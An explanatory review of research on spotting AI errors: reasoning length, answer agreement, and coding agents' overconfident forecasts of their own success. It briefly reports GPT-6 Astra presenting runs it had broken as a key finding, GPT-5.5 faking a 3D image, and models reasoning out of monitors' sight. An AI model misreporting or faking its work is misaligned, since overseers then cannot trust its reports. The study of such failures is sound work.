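Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token, and log 4, or 1.39, when four tokens are equally likely. A forking token is one that appears, on average, at points of high entropy. In the reasoning models, the median rank correlation between length and the number of times the 50 highest-entropy tokens appeared was well above 0.8. For OpenThinker2-32B, counting these tokens gave an average AUROC of 0.74, against 0.73 for length. Counting a single word, chosen for each dataset, gave 0.72, and the word was "maybe" on seven of the ten datasets. The 0.72 is somewhat too high because the researchers chose the words after seeing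 which answers were right.

Combining the count with length barely improved on the count alone, so the two carry nearly the same information. This may be because traces grow longer when the model reaches many forks, or just because longer texts contain more of every common word.

Longer reasoning might also just reflect harder problems. To check, Devic and colleagues gave OpenThinker2-32B 10,000 mathematics problems that GPT-4o had rated for difficulty. Correct answers took more reasoning on problems rated harder, but among problems with the same rating, length still separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance. GPT-4o's ratings control only roughly for difficulty, since two problems with the same rating may not be equally hard for another model.

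*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) used a stricter control by comparing attempts at the same problem, with data from people and six open reasoning models. On the visual puzzles of H-ARC and the intuitive-reasoning questions of INTUIT, models that failed a problem tended to write more than models that solved it. On INTUIT, successful traces were about 28% shorter. People showed the opposite pattern on H-ARC, where successful attempts took about 27% longer, partly because some people gave up early. On a third task, Cortes, whether models wrote more when they failed depended on the statistical method, and each model made only five to eight errors. Each model tried each problem only once, so the results can't show whether a given model writes more when it fails a problem than when it solves the same one.

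The third possible explanation is the way training accounts for answer length. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method for reasoning models, samples several answers to a question and gives each an advantage, a score for how much better or worse it is than the group's average. It then divides the advantage by the answer's length. With an advantage of −1, each token of a 1,000-token wrong answer gets a penalty of 0.001, while each token of a 4,000-token wrong answer gets only 0.00025. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, and it favors short right answers over long ones.

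Devic and colleagues trained a 7B model with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, a version without the division that causes GRPO's length bias. The average AUROC of length rose from 0.56 before training to 0.585 with GRPO and 0.59 with Dr. GRPO. The signal therefore doesn't depend on the length bias. But both gains were small and leave most of the difference between this model and OpenThinker2-32B unexplained.

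### Competition mathematics and multiple choice

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, examined whether length is informative because of reasoning training. Like Kumaran, Althoubi switched reasoning on and off in Qwen3 models, using the 8B and 32B versions. Althoubi also tested two Olmo 3 models that reason and two Gemma 3 models that don't. Each answered 1,171 problems eight times.

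On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, length had an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.93 in all eight cases. The average was 0.872 with reasoning and 0.878 without. Gemma 3 27B, which had no reasoning training, had the highest value. Althoubi had recorded the opposite prediction beforehand.

The type of test mattered much more. Across models, length reached an AUROC of 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended mathematics, but only 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple choice. Althoubi attributes this to answer length varying widely on competition problems but not on multiple-choice questions. Most of Devic and colleagues' datasets resemble the multiple-choice tests, which would explain their lower scores.

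The comparison leaves some doubt about the cause because subject and answer format change together: all three of Althoubi's open-ended benchmarks are competition mathematics, and neither multiple-choice benchmark is. Reasoning training also seems to matter on knowledge questions, where the models of Devic and colleagues did better than the Qwen2.5 models they came from. But Althoubi's results show that length can be a strong signal without such training.

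Multiple choice also limits how well any signal can do, because lucky guesses look just like unlucky ones. Suppose a model with accuracy $a$ knows the answers to a share $K$ of the questions and guesses the rest, with a chance $c$ of guessing right. Althoubi derives the highest possible AUROC as follows:

$$K = \frac{a-c}{1-c}, \qquad \text{ceiling} = \frac{K}{a} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{(1-K)\,c}{a}$$

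The first part of the ceiling is the share of right answers that the model reached without guessing, which a perfect signal could rank above every wrong answer. The second part covers the lucky guesses, which no signal can distinguish from unlucky ones. Gemma 3 12B got 38.6% of the questions right on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions with four options. By this formula, it answered 18% of the questions correctly without guessing, more than half of its right answers were lucky guesses, and no signal could have exceeded an AUROC of 0.735.

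### Length hidden inside other signals

Expressions of doubt seem more closely related to uncertainty than length is, but in one test they were more common in long answers mainly because those answers had more words. Althoubi counted words such as "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps" in Qwen3-8B's answers on MATH-500, and the count predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.807. With the part of the count that length could predict removed, the AUROC was 0.474, slightly worse than guessing. Dividing the count by length, a gentler correction, left an AUROC of 0.611.

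Length doesn't always explain the extra hedging in failed traces, though. On H-ARC, Wang found 0.43 more hedging expressions per 1,000 characters in failed traces than in successful ones, after controlling for length, problem and model. On Cortes, failed traces contained more repetition. The signs of failure in a model's writing seem to vary by task, so a list of warning words drawn up for mathematics may not work elsewhere.

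More sophisticated scores can depend on length too. Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, tested 13 ways of scoring uncertainty on Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Magistral 1.1 with four benchmarks. They then sorted the answers to each benchmark into ten groups of similar length and measured AUROC within each group. Length itself fell from 0.686 to 0.524, as it had to, since little variation in length remained. The result is more informative for the other scores:

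| Score | AUROC, all answers | AUROC, answers of similar length |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer length | 0.686 | 0.524 |
| TokUR | 0.696 | 0.602 |
| Agreement in meaning among ten samples | 0.678 | 0.660 |
| Average entropy per token | 0.673 | 0.658 |
| U-Lens | 0.711 | 0.693 |

TokUR adds small random changes to the model's weights and measures how much its token probabilities move. It needs five passes through the model but beat a plain token count by only 0.01, and much of its apparent performance came from length. U-Lens, the researchers' own method, looks for directions associated with doubt in the model's internal activations and multiplies the result by average entropy. Operators of closed models cannot use it because it requires access to those activations.

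### New benchmarks and new model families

Of the signals Althoubi compared, length transferred least well from MATH-500 to the four other benchmarks. Its AUROC fell in all eight cases, by 0.079 to 0.220, and in six of them no other signal's AUROC fell further. Two of the four benchmarks were multiple-choice tests, so some of the drop may reflect the limit that guessing places on AUROC.

A fixed cap has another problem that AUROC within a single benchmark doesn't show. The table gives Althoubi's results for Qwen3-8B with reasoning on. The last column is the share of problems on which the model got fewer than half of its eight attempts right.

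| Benchmark | Average tokens per answer | Problems mostly answered wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (ten options) | 4,896 | 15% |
| MATH-500 | 5,251 | 3% |
| GPQA-Diamond (four options) | 9,458 | 34% |
| AMC (mathematics contest) | 10,376 | 6% |
| AIME (harder mathematics contest) | 16,058 | 17% |

A cap of 12,000 tokens would stop an average-length AIME answer but allow an average-length GPQA answer, even though the model failed twice as often on GPQA. Even if longer answers are wrong more often within every benchmark, length can be a poor guide to errors when an operator mixes different kinds of task.

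Token probabilities can also be hard to interpret when a model reasons before answering. Althoubi fitted a formula on MATH-500 that predicts correctness from six signals, including length, agreement and the log-probability of the answer's tokens. For Qwen3-8B, the weight on log-probability was +0.129 with reasoning off and −0.176 with it on, so with reasoning on, a higher answer probability lowered the predicted chance of being correct. The 32B version had negative weights in both modes, so Althoubi claims a reversal only for the smaller model. Each weight also depends on the other five signals, so this result doesn't prove that, judged on probability alone, more probable answers are more likely to be wrong.

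The reversal is plausible because a reasoning model has usually reached its answer before writing it down, and it can be just as confident in that answer when its reasoning was wrong.

When Althoubi applied the fitted scores to another model family, their ranking of answers held up better than their calibration. Five of six transfers had an AUROC between 0.806 and 0.864, close to what the formulas achieved on their own families. But a formula fitted on Gemma 3 had an ECE of 0.343 on Olmo 3, compared with 0.097 for Olmo 3's own formula. An operator who changes model families can often keep using the scores to order answers for review, but has to reset any confidence floor with data from the new model.

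### One cap for four models

Even on a single benchmark, a long answer can be a stronger sign of error for some models than for others. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) had four reasoning models answer 150 MATH-500 problems three times each, and divided each model's 450 answers into ten equal groups by length. DeepSeek-R1 was right 93% of the time in the third- and fourth-shortest groups and 44% of the time in the longest. Accuracy fell from 91% to 24% for R1-Distill-7B, a small model trained on R1's outputs, and from a peak of 93% to 73% for QwQ-32B.

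Qwen3-30B-Thinking was right 84% of the time in the group with its longest reasoning, slightly above its overall accuracy of 81%. Zhai and colleagues describe its curve as essentially flat. That description fits the seven longest groups, but accuracy was clearly higher in the three shortest, reaching 100% in one. Each group has only 45 answers, so small differences between neighboring groups mean little.

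The next table shows the estimated effect of a single cap of 2,250 words, based on these results. The estimate treats each group as entirely above or below the cap, depending on its average length.

| Model | Answers over the cap | Wrong, of all answers | Wrong, of answers over the cap | Share of all errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20% | 20% | 47% | 46% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 20% | 29% | 62% | 43% |
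| QwQ-32B | 30% | 22% | 31% | 42% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 50% | 19% | 25% | 66% |

For the two R1 models, the cap is a reasonable way to choose answers for review, since the flagged answers are more than twice as likely to be wrong as the average answer. For Qwen3, it sends half of all answers to reviewers, and three out of four of those answers are right. If the software discarded long answers instead, Qwen3 would solve 44% of the problems rather than 81%, and DeepSeek-R1 would fall from 80% to 69%.

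Setting a separate length cap for each model would help, except for Qwen3. Among the longest tenth of each model's answers, 76% are wrong for R1-Distill-7B, 56% for DeepSeek-R1, 27% for QwQ and 16% for Qwen3. A reviewer would find slightly more of Qwen3's errors by picking answers at random than by checking the longest ones.

The contrast between the models may be partly an artifact of the experiment, since a length limit rather than failed reasoning could explain some of DeepSeek-R1's steep decline. Zhai and colleagues report a limit of 8,192 tokens per trace. DeepSeek-R1's longest group averaged about 4,500 words of mathematics, which may come close to that limit, so some of its traces may have ended before they reached an answer. Qwen3's longest group averaged 8,898 words, which is too long to fit in 8,192 tokens, so the limit can't have worked the same way for that model.

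A cap can also tell the model to answer immediately. Zhai and colleagues tested something close to this on traces that had ended in a right answer. They cut each trace after its first step, then after its second, and so on, and made the model answer each time. With $k^{\star}$ as the first cut that produced the right answer and $N$ as the number of steps in the full trace, they defined redundancy as

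$$\rho = 1 - \frac{k^{\star}}{N}$$

If a model could already answer correctly after four steps of a 40-step trace, the trace has a redundancy of 90%. Average redundancy on MATH-500 and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, ranged from 61% to 93%. In six of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, the first step was enough for a correct answer in at least half of the traces. The hardest MATH-500 problems needed 16 to 32 steps on average.

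This suggests that asking for an immediate answer would save many of the correct answers that a discarding cap throws away. The measure doesn't give the accuracy of such a rule, because it leaves out problems the model got wrong and counts the first successful cut even if the model would have answered wrongly at a later one. An operator also can't know which cut will work.

Zhai and colleagues trace the extra writing to training that rewards only the final answer. In their mathematical model, solving a problem takes a certain number of successful steps, and another attempt at a step can only improve the chance of reaching that number, so no policy with a finite average number of steps is optimal. The analysis leaves out the possibility that further reasoning changes a right answer to a wrong one, but it offers one reason why some AI models write a great deal even when they are not having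 difficulty.

### Length as a symptom and length as a cause

Capping the length of reasoning would prevent some errors if the extra length caused them. If the length is only a symptom, an operator can still use the cap to identify answers to check, but it won't make those answers better.

Braun and colleagues isolated the effect of length by adding text that could not contain any reasoning. They asked Gemma 4 a set of 24 short factual questions, such as the color of snow, and first recorded its answers with an empty reasoning block. They then filled the block with up to 20,000 tokens of counting ("1, 2, 3" and so on). At every length, the original answer was still the model's most likely one. A length cap would have flagged the answer "white" after 20,000 tokens, even though the answer had not changed.

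The padding also distorted other scores, even though the answer stayed the same. Scores that add up uncertainty over all tokens, including TokUR, rose with every number in the sequence. Scores that take an average moved toward the value for counting, which is very predictable, so the model appeared more certain.

These questions were easy, and counting can't mislead a model the way a bad argument can. The effect of adding real reasoning depends on how much the model already does. Turning reasoning on in Althoubi's Qwen3 models raised average output from about 1,400 tokens to 6,300 and cut the share of problems they mostly got wrong from 37% to 14%. But Ghosal and colleagues (2025), as Althoubi recounts, found that making a reasoning model continue past its natural stopping point made its answers more scattered and less accurate.

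A model can benefit from reasoning at length even though its longest answers are its least reliable. Similarly, patients with long hospital stays tend to be sicker, but sending everyone home after three days would not make them healthier. For most of the models here, long reasoning is grounds for checking an answer, but a much tighter cap on reasoning length risks removing the work that made the other answers right.

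### Wrong answers that agree

Since length transfers badly, an operator may prefer to sample several answers and check whether they agree. Agreement was the strongest single signal in Althoubi's tests, but it depends on the model's mistakes being different. Suppose a model answers a problem eight times and is right twice. The right answer wins with two votes if the six wrong answers all differ, but if five of them are the same, that wrong answer wins five to two and looks well supported.

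Althoubi measured this with the collision index, the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem, drawn at random, are identical. With $n$ wrong answers, of which $n_a$ give the particular answer $a$, the index is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a (n_a - 1)}{n (n - 1)}$$

In the example, $C$ is 0 when all six wrong answers differ and 20/30, or 0.67, when five of them match. Turning reasoning on raised the average index in all ten comparisons. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51, and for Qwen3-32B on MMLU-Pro, from 0.59 to 0.77. Reasoning leaves harder problems unsolved, but that doesn't fully explain the increase. Among problems on which both modes made at least two errors, the index was still higher with reasoning in all nine comparisons that had enough data.

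Reasoning also reduced the number of problems where this matters, because the models made fewer mistakes. The two effects roughly canceled out, so the overall benefit of voting changed little. Agreement became a slightly weaker signal but remained a good one. For Qwen3-8B, the AUROC of agreement was 0.952 on MATH-500 without reasoning and 0.918 with it, and on the other benchmarks it was 0.869 and 0.805.

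Repeated sampling is worst at finding the remaining errors. Tan and colleagues (2025), whose work Althoubi cites, tested a check that measures how much the meaning of sampled answers varies. It had an AUROC of 0.88 for errors that changed from sample to sample, but only 0.46 for errors that every sample repeated. Drawing more samples doesn't help much with repeated errors, because the new samples tend to make the same mistake.

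Giving some votes more weight didn't solve the problem either. Althoubi weighted each answer by its length, its token probabilities or another signal, and also tried a fitted combination of six signals. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark was significantly better than a plain majority vote. The weighted vote chose the same answer as the majority vote 98.5% of the time.

### Warnings from the first 300 tokens

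Length can't serve as an early warning. After 300 tokens, every unfinished trace is 300 tokens long, so an operator can't tell from length which ones will reach 10,000. An early signal has to come from what happens within those tokens.

In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) measured uncertainty at every token and summarized how it changed over the trace, including its average level near the beginning, middle and end, its slope, and how closely the changes followed a straight line. They trained simple classifiers to predict from these features whether the final answer would be right. On GSM8K, the best AUROC was 0.807 with the full trace and 0.801 with only the first 300 tokens. Uncertainty was generally higher in traces that ended in a wrong answer, and in most cases it fell less over the course of those traces.

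The result comes from five small models (0.5 to 8 billion parameters) and fairly easy problems. Solutions to grade-school word problems are often short, so the first 300 tokens may be most of a trace. On ProntoQA, a set of logic puzzles, two of the models were close to chance even with the full trace. The method also needs the model's token probabilities, its gradients for some of the features, and a set of answers already marked right or wrong. This makes it much less convenient than counting tokens, though it could in principle stop a bad attempt before the model generates thousands of tokens.

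### Reasoning that is not written down

Early detection and length caps both depend on the model writing out the difficult part of its work. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. In one of its tests, described by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote down no working and still solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could only do this with problems that would take about 6 minutes.

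A token count measures only the reasoning that a model writes out. If a new model does more of its reasoning internally, its traces on hard problems may be shorter than the old model's without its answers being more reliable. A cap that flagged one in ten of the old model's answers might then flag almost none of the new model's, and the drop in warnings would look like an improvement. To find out whether the answers had improved, an operator would also have to check a sample of those with short traces.

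## Coding agents that predict their own success

A coding agent fixes a bug by producing a patch, a set of changes to the project's files, which can take a quarter of an hour and many commands. The operator has to decide whether to start the run, whether to let it continue, and whether to accept the patch. A forecast of whether the whole run will succeed could help with each decision. These forecasts are also easy to test in programming, because automated tests can determine whether a patch works.

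Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, collected coding agents' forecasts of their own success before, during and after each task. They drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of demanding changes to real software projects. A typical solution alters 107 lines across four files. GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 27% and Gemini 3 Pro 22%.

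### What each forecaster could see

Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate agent, running on the same underlying model as the agent doing the work, for the probability of success. Differences between a model's forecasts therefore reflect what the forecaster saw and the wording of the question, rather than a gap in ability.

Before the coding agent started, the forecaster had the task description and the project's files. It could search the code and read the history of past changes, but it could not edit or run anything. During the work, it read the agent's run up to the 25%, 50% and 75% points, with instructions to consider whether the approach was sound and whether the agent seemed confused. After the agent finished, the forecaster reviewed the proposed patch and could explore the project with the patch applied.

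A second reviewer saw the same finished patch, but its prompt told it to look for flaws, such as unusual inputs that the patch would handle wrongly, before giving a probability. Kaddour and colleagues call this adversarial review.

No forecaster could run the tests, so the experiment measures how well a model judges code by reading it. A reviewer that can also run the project's tests might do better.

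### High forecasts for failing patches

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average forecast after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average forecast, bug-hunting review | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
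| AUROC, bug-hunting review | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Every model's average forecast after the work was more than twice its success rate. Gemini's forecasts before the work averaged 99%, so they could hardly differ between riskier and safer tasks.

All nine sets of forecasts in the table have worse Brier scores than a forecaster with no information would get by answering "50%" every time. That forecaster would be off by 0.5 on every run and score 0.25. The scores in the table range from 0.26 for Claude's bug-hunting review to 0.77 for Gemini's forecast before the work.

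Ranking was weak too. For all three models, AUROC was lower after the work than before it, even though the later forecaster could see the patch. But none of the differences is statistically significant, and the 95% confidence intervals are wide. GPT's went from 0.50–0.75 before the work to 0.46–0.70 after it, and Claude's went from 0.49–0.78 to 0.42–0.67. If the direction of each model's change were a coin toss, all three would change in the same direction a quarter of the time. There is no sign that seeing the patch helped, but the results are too imprecise to establish that it hurt.

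Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing the patch could make predictions less accurate because a plausible patch draws attention away from the difficulty of the task. In one example, the agent had to add a new dark-mode setting to qutebrowser, a web browser. The forecaster that had seen only the task gave a 45% chance of success. It considered the biggest risk to be that the agent would need to know the exact name of a setting in Chromium, the underlying browser engine, without looking it up. The reviewer that saw the patch found its logic sound and gave an 82% chance, but the patch failed.

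### A floor at 0.7

Suppose an operator automatically accepts patches with a forecast of at least 0.7 and sends the rest to a human. Across all the models and prompts, 62% of the forecasts for failing tasks were 0.7 or higher, so this rule would accept most failures. The share was 72% for the ordinary review after the work, where an operator would normally apply such a rule. The opposite mistake was much rarer, since only 11% of forecasts for successful tasks were below 0.3.

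The three models produced 300 patches, of which 84 worked and 216 failed. About 156 of the failing patches (72%) would pass the floor. Even if every working patch also passed, 65% of the accepted patches would be broken, compared with 72% without a floor. The real share would be higher, because the forecasts for working and failing patches overlapped almost completely and the floor would have stopped many working ones.

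A higher floor would do little for Gemini, whose forecasts after the work sat close to 100% for good and bad patches alike.

Newer models solve far more of these tasks. LeoDex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5* gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro. A model that succeeds that often could forecast 77% on average, as Gemini 3 Pro did, and be slightly underconfident. Its forecasts might still be useless for finding the remaining failures. If 200 of 1,000 patches failed and 72% of those had forecasts of at least 0.7, 144 broken patches would pass the 0.7 floor. An improvement in calibration between models may therefore come entirely from better coding, so an operator has to check separately whether failed patches get lower forecasts than successful ones.

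### Falling confidence that doesn't find failures

An operator who wants to stop failing runs early needs a forecast that falls when a run goes wrong. The forecasts that Kaddour and colleagues collected during runs did fall. The table gives the average forecast at each point, with AUROC in brackets.

| Share of the run seen | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
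| 50% | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
| 75% | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |

Confidence fell over the course of 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's. But it fell in both successful and failed runs, and the average forecasts for the two groups stayed within 0.05 of each other throughout. Claude's forecasts fell slightly more in successful runs (by 0.46) than in failed ones (by 0.38), so a sharp drop would have been a slightly misleading warning of failure. Gemini's AUROC improved as its runs went on, but with only 22 successes, that could easily be chance.

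Claude's average confidence began 31 percentage points above its success rate and ended 10 points below it. It was fairly accurate at the halfway mark, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.19, but mostly because an average that falls from above the success rate to below it has to pass near it at some point.

Because of this decline, a fixed floor of 0.7 checked at the 75% mark would stop at least three quarters of Claude's runs, including most of those that were going to succeed. The average forecast at that point was 17%, so no more than a quarter of the runs could have had a forecast of 0.7 or higher.

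### Asking for bugs instead of approval

One task was to add an extra identifier to the search results of OpenLibrary, an online book catalog. The agent's patch added the identifier, `id_project_runeberg`, to the list of fields that the software fetches from its search index by default. The change was small and followed the style of the entries for other providers. The ordinary reviewer noted this, concluded that the patch should expose the identifier, and gave the patch an 85% chance of being correct.

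The bug-hunting reviewer followed the data one step further, to `get_doc`, the function that builds the user's reply from the fetched fields. That function copies only certain fields, and the new identifier wasn't among them, so the reply would omit it even if the index returned it. The reviewer called the patch incomplete and gave it a 25% chance of success, and the patch did fail.

The ordinary reviewer checked whether the added line looked right, but the error was in code that the patch didn't change. Instructing the reviewer to look for problems gives it a reason to read that code.

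Bug-hunting doesn't always work this well. In another of the paper's examples, the ordinary reviewer gave a failing patch 92%, and the bug-hunting reviewer described the possible problems it found as minor and gave 85%. Across all failing patches, bug-hunting reduced the share with a forecast of at least 0.7 from 72% to 45%. About 97 of the 216 failing patches would then pass the floor, instead of 156. Even if all 84 working patches passed too, more than half of the accepted patches would still be broken.

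Bug hunting took an average of 23.4 steps and cost $0.52 per patch, compared with 12.7 steps and $0.23 for the ordinary review. The extra 29 cents is small compared with the cost of an engineer's time, so it is worth spending if it helps identify bad patches.

### Lower scores and better ranking

A prompt that makes a reviewer more critical can reduce overconfidence in two ways. It can lower every score by a similar amount, or it can lower the scores of bad patches more than those of good ones.

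In an invented example, an agent forecasts success probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 for two working patches, and 0.8 and 0.6 for two broken ones. The average forecast is 0.75, but only half of the patches work. Subtracting 0.25 from every score lowers the average to 0.5, which matches the actual success rate, but AUROC stays at 0.75 because the ranking doesn't change. Subtracting 0.25 from only the broken patches' original scores lowers them to 0.55 and 0.35. The average is still too high at 0.625, but a threshold of 0.6 now separates the working patches from the broken ones.

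GPT's forecasts mostly shifted uniformly. Bug hunting lowered them by about 0.11 for one group and 0.12 for the other, a difference that chance could easily explain, and AUROC fell from 0.58 to 0.55. An operator could have achieved nearly the same result without bug hunting by raising the floor from 0.7 to about 0.82.

Kaddour and colleagues also tried correcting GPT's ordinary forecasts with Platt scaling, which passes each score $c$ through an S-shaped curve:

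$$c' = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(ac + b)}}$$

Fitting $a$ and $b$ to runs with known outcomes reduced ECE from 0.42 to 0.01, while bug hunting reduced it only to 0.30. The paper doesn't report whether the curve was tested on tasks other than those used to fit it, so the error may be higher than 0.01 on new tasks. The correction also leaves the ranking unchanged when $a$ is positive. With an AUROC of 0.58, well-calibrated forecasts would mostly have to be close to the base rate of 35%. They would accurately reflect the reviewer's limited ability to tell successes from failures, but a floor of 0.7 would reject nearly everything.

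For the other two models, bug hunting may have added information. Gemini's forecasts fell by 0.18 for failing patches and 0.05 for working ones, and its AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.57. Claude's fell by 0.16 and 0.08, and its AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64. Neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.18 and p = 0.09), so the improvement in ranking needs a larger test before anyone relies on it.

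Kaddour and colleagues also found that combining forecasts could improve ranking while worsening calibration. For GPT, taking the higher of the forecasts made before and after the work gave the best AUROC of any method, 0.68, but the worst ECE, 0.44. Taking the lower gave a better ECE, 0.32, but an AUROC of only 0.57. The higher forecast might have been the better signal once corrected with a curve.

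### Agents that forecast their own runs

In these tests, the forecaster looked at another agent's work. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked agents to forecast their own success. They gave ten OpenAI and Claude models 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an older and easier set of software repairs, with a limit of 70 tool calls. After every call, the agent had to estimate its chance of completing the task successfully. They told it in the prompt that accurate forecasts mattered more than solving the task.

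All ten models were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became substantially less overconfident. Kaddour and colleagues, by contrast, found that confidence fell. The two studies used different benchmarks and models, but they also differed in who made the forecast. Barkan and colleagues asked an agent about work it was still doing, while Kaddour and colleagues showed a fresh agent an unfinished transcript and told it to look for signs of confusion. Whether confidence rises or falls may therefore depend on who makes the forecast and on the wording of the prompt.

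The Sonnet models' ranking of their runs improved early on and then fell below its starting level. They quickly became more confident on tasks they went on to solve than on the rest, but their confidence on the other tasks then gradually rose and closed the gap. A forecast taken fairly early would therefore have been more useful than one taken near the end. Most of the OpenAI models improved steadily, so the best time to ask for a forecast depends on the model. Only four of the ten models ranked their runs significantly better after finishing than after the first step, and reasoning models did no better than the others.

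Barkan and colleagues also asked models to predict their success on 1,140 short Python tasks before attempting them. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most ranked the tasks by likelihood of success better than chance. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and seemed to rank the tasks better, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

They then tested whether a model could use its forecasts to make money. It received nine offers of work in a row, each with a programming task that it could accept or decline. A correct solution earned $1 and a wrong one cost $1. The model saw the results of the tasks it had accepted, and half of all the tasks were beyond it. If it accepts a share $t$ of the tasks it can solve and a share $f$ of those it can't, its average profit per offer is

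$$\tfrac{1}{2}t - \tfrac{1}{2}f$$

A model that accepts every task, or accepts tasks at random, earns nothing. One that accepts 65% of the solvable tasks and 35% of the others earns 15 cents per offer, while one that predicts its success perfectly would earn 50 cents.

After failing some tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the offers, and its profit rose. It did not get better at ranking the tasks, but being more selective let it profit from its existing ability to tell easy tasks from hard ones. GPT-4.1 kept accepting about as many offers as before, and its profit stayed close to zero. Lowering a model's confidence across all tasks can therefore raise profit considerably if the model has been accepting too many offers and its ranking is at least somewhat better than chance. Ranking was probably easier than usual here, because Barkan and colleagues chose tasks that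 the original models had either all solved or all failed.

Each model accepted offers when its stated confidence was above a fairly consistent threshold and declined them when it was below. This agrees with Kumaran's finding that stated confidence is a better predictor of what a model will do than of whether it is right. The models made bad decisions mainly because their forecasts were too high.

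### Judging one's own work

A reviewer built on the same model as the coding agent might also be too generous because the work resembles its own, a bias researchers call self-preference. Kaddour and colleagues checked for it by having GPT and Gemini review each other's patches, using a sample of only 25. Both reviewers preferred GPT's patches. GPT gave its own patches an average of 74% and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%. GPT's patches also worked more often in the main experiment. A difference in quality, or in how convincing the patches looked, explains these numbers at least as well as self-preference does.

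A larger study, by Jinming Yang and colleagues, gives clearer evidence of a bias. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that across the study's 20 models, greater capability did not reduce self-preference and sometimes increased it. This bias matters most to an operator when an agent chooses between its own patch and one it did not write.

Even an unbiased reviewer may lack the skill to notice a mistake. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which covers freelance work, describes a 3D image that GPT-5.5 had faked. Spotting the fake required opening the project and inspecting the geometry, which an AI judge won't do if it can't operate the software reliably. Newer models can also misread their own failures. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment for the research group Epoch AI in which GPT-6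 Astra set a token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models it was testing.

Using a reviewer from another company addresses favoritism, but not mistakes that both models overlook. In the small test by Kaddour and colleagues, GPT's ECE was 0.38 on its own patches and 0.44 on Gemini's, while Gemini's was 0.56 on both. Trusting several models when they agree had a similar weakness. Before the work began, all three models made the same prediction, success or failure, on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those unanimous predictions were correct. With bug-hunting review, they agreed on 44% of the tasks and were correct on 38% of those.

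## Stated confidence against a simple step count on long tasks

Asking an agent to forecast success at every step takes extra tokens and careful wording, while the step count is already in the log. The forecast is therefore worth collecting only if it adds information that the count doesn't provide. Lin and colleagues compared agents' forecasts with predictions based on the step number alone. On the longest runs in their tests, the step number was a much better predictor.

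### Two tasks and a baseline that only counts

The shorter task used HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The agent had at most six steps, and at each step it could look up an article by title or give its final answer. Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024, got 66% of 300 questions right. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger commercial model, got 72% of the same questions right.

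The longer task used ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores with a limit of 50 steps. Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in 51% of its 512 attempts at 134 games. Llama-3.1-8B succeeded in 32% of its 416 attempts at the same games.

At every step, the agents stated their confidence in that step and forecast whether the run would succeed. Lin and colleagues scored each forecast against the run's outcome, so a 30-step run supplied 30 forecasts with the same outcome.

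Their baseline turns the current step number $t$ into a probability of success:

$$\hat{p}(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + bt)}}$$

They fitted $a$ and $b$ on one part of the runs and tested the result on the rest. If $b$ is negative, the probability falls with every step. The baseline uses no information about the task or the agent's work, and a live monitor could compute it at step $t$.

### The better signal depends on the task

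The table gives the results for the three open models. AUROC and expected calibration error (ECE) cover the forecasts from all steps together.

| Model and task | AUROC, success forecast | AUROC, step count | ECE, success forecast | ECE, step count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 0.591 | 0.562 | 0.125 | 0.046 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 0.533 | 0.755 | 0.209 | 0.021 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 0.293 | 0.768 | 0.650 | 0.009 |

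On ALFWorld, step count ranked runs better than either model's forecasts did, was better calibrated, and had a better Brier score. These differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On HotpotQA, Qwen's forecasts ranked runs slightly better than step count did, but the difference was not significant after the same correction.

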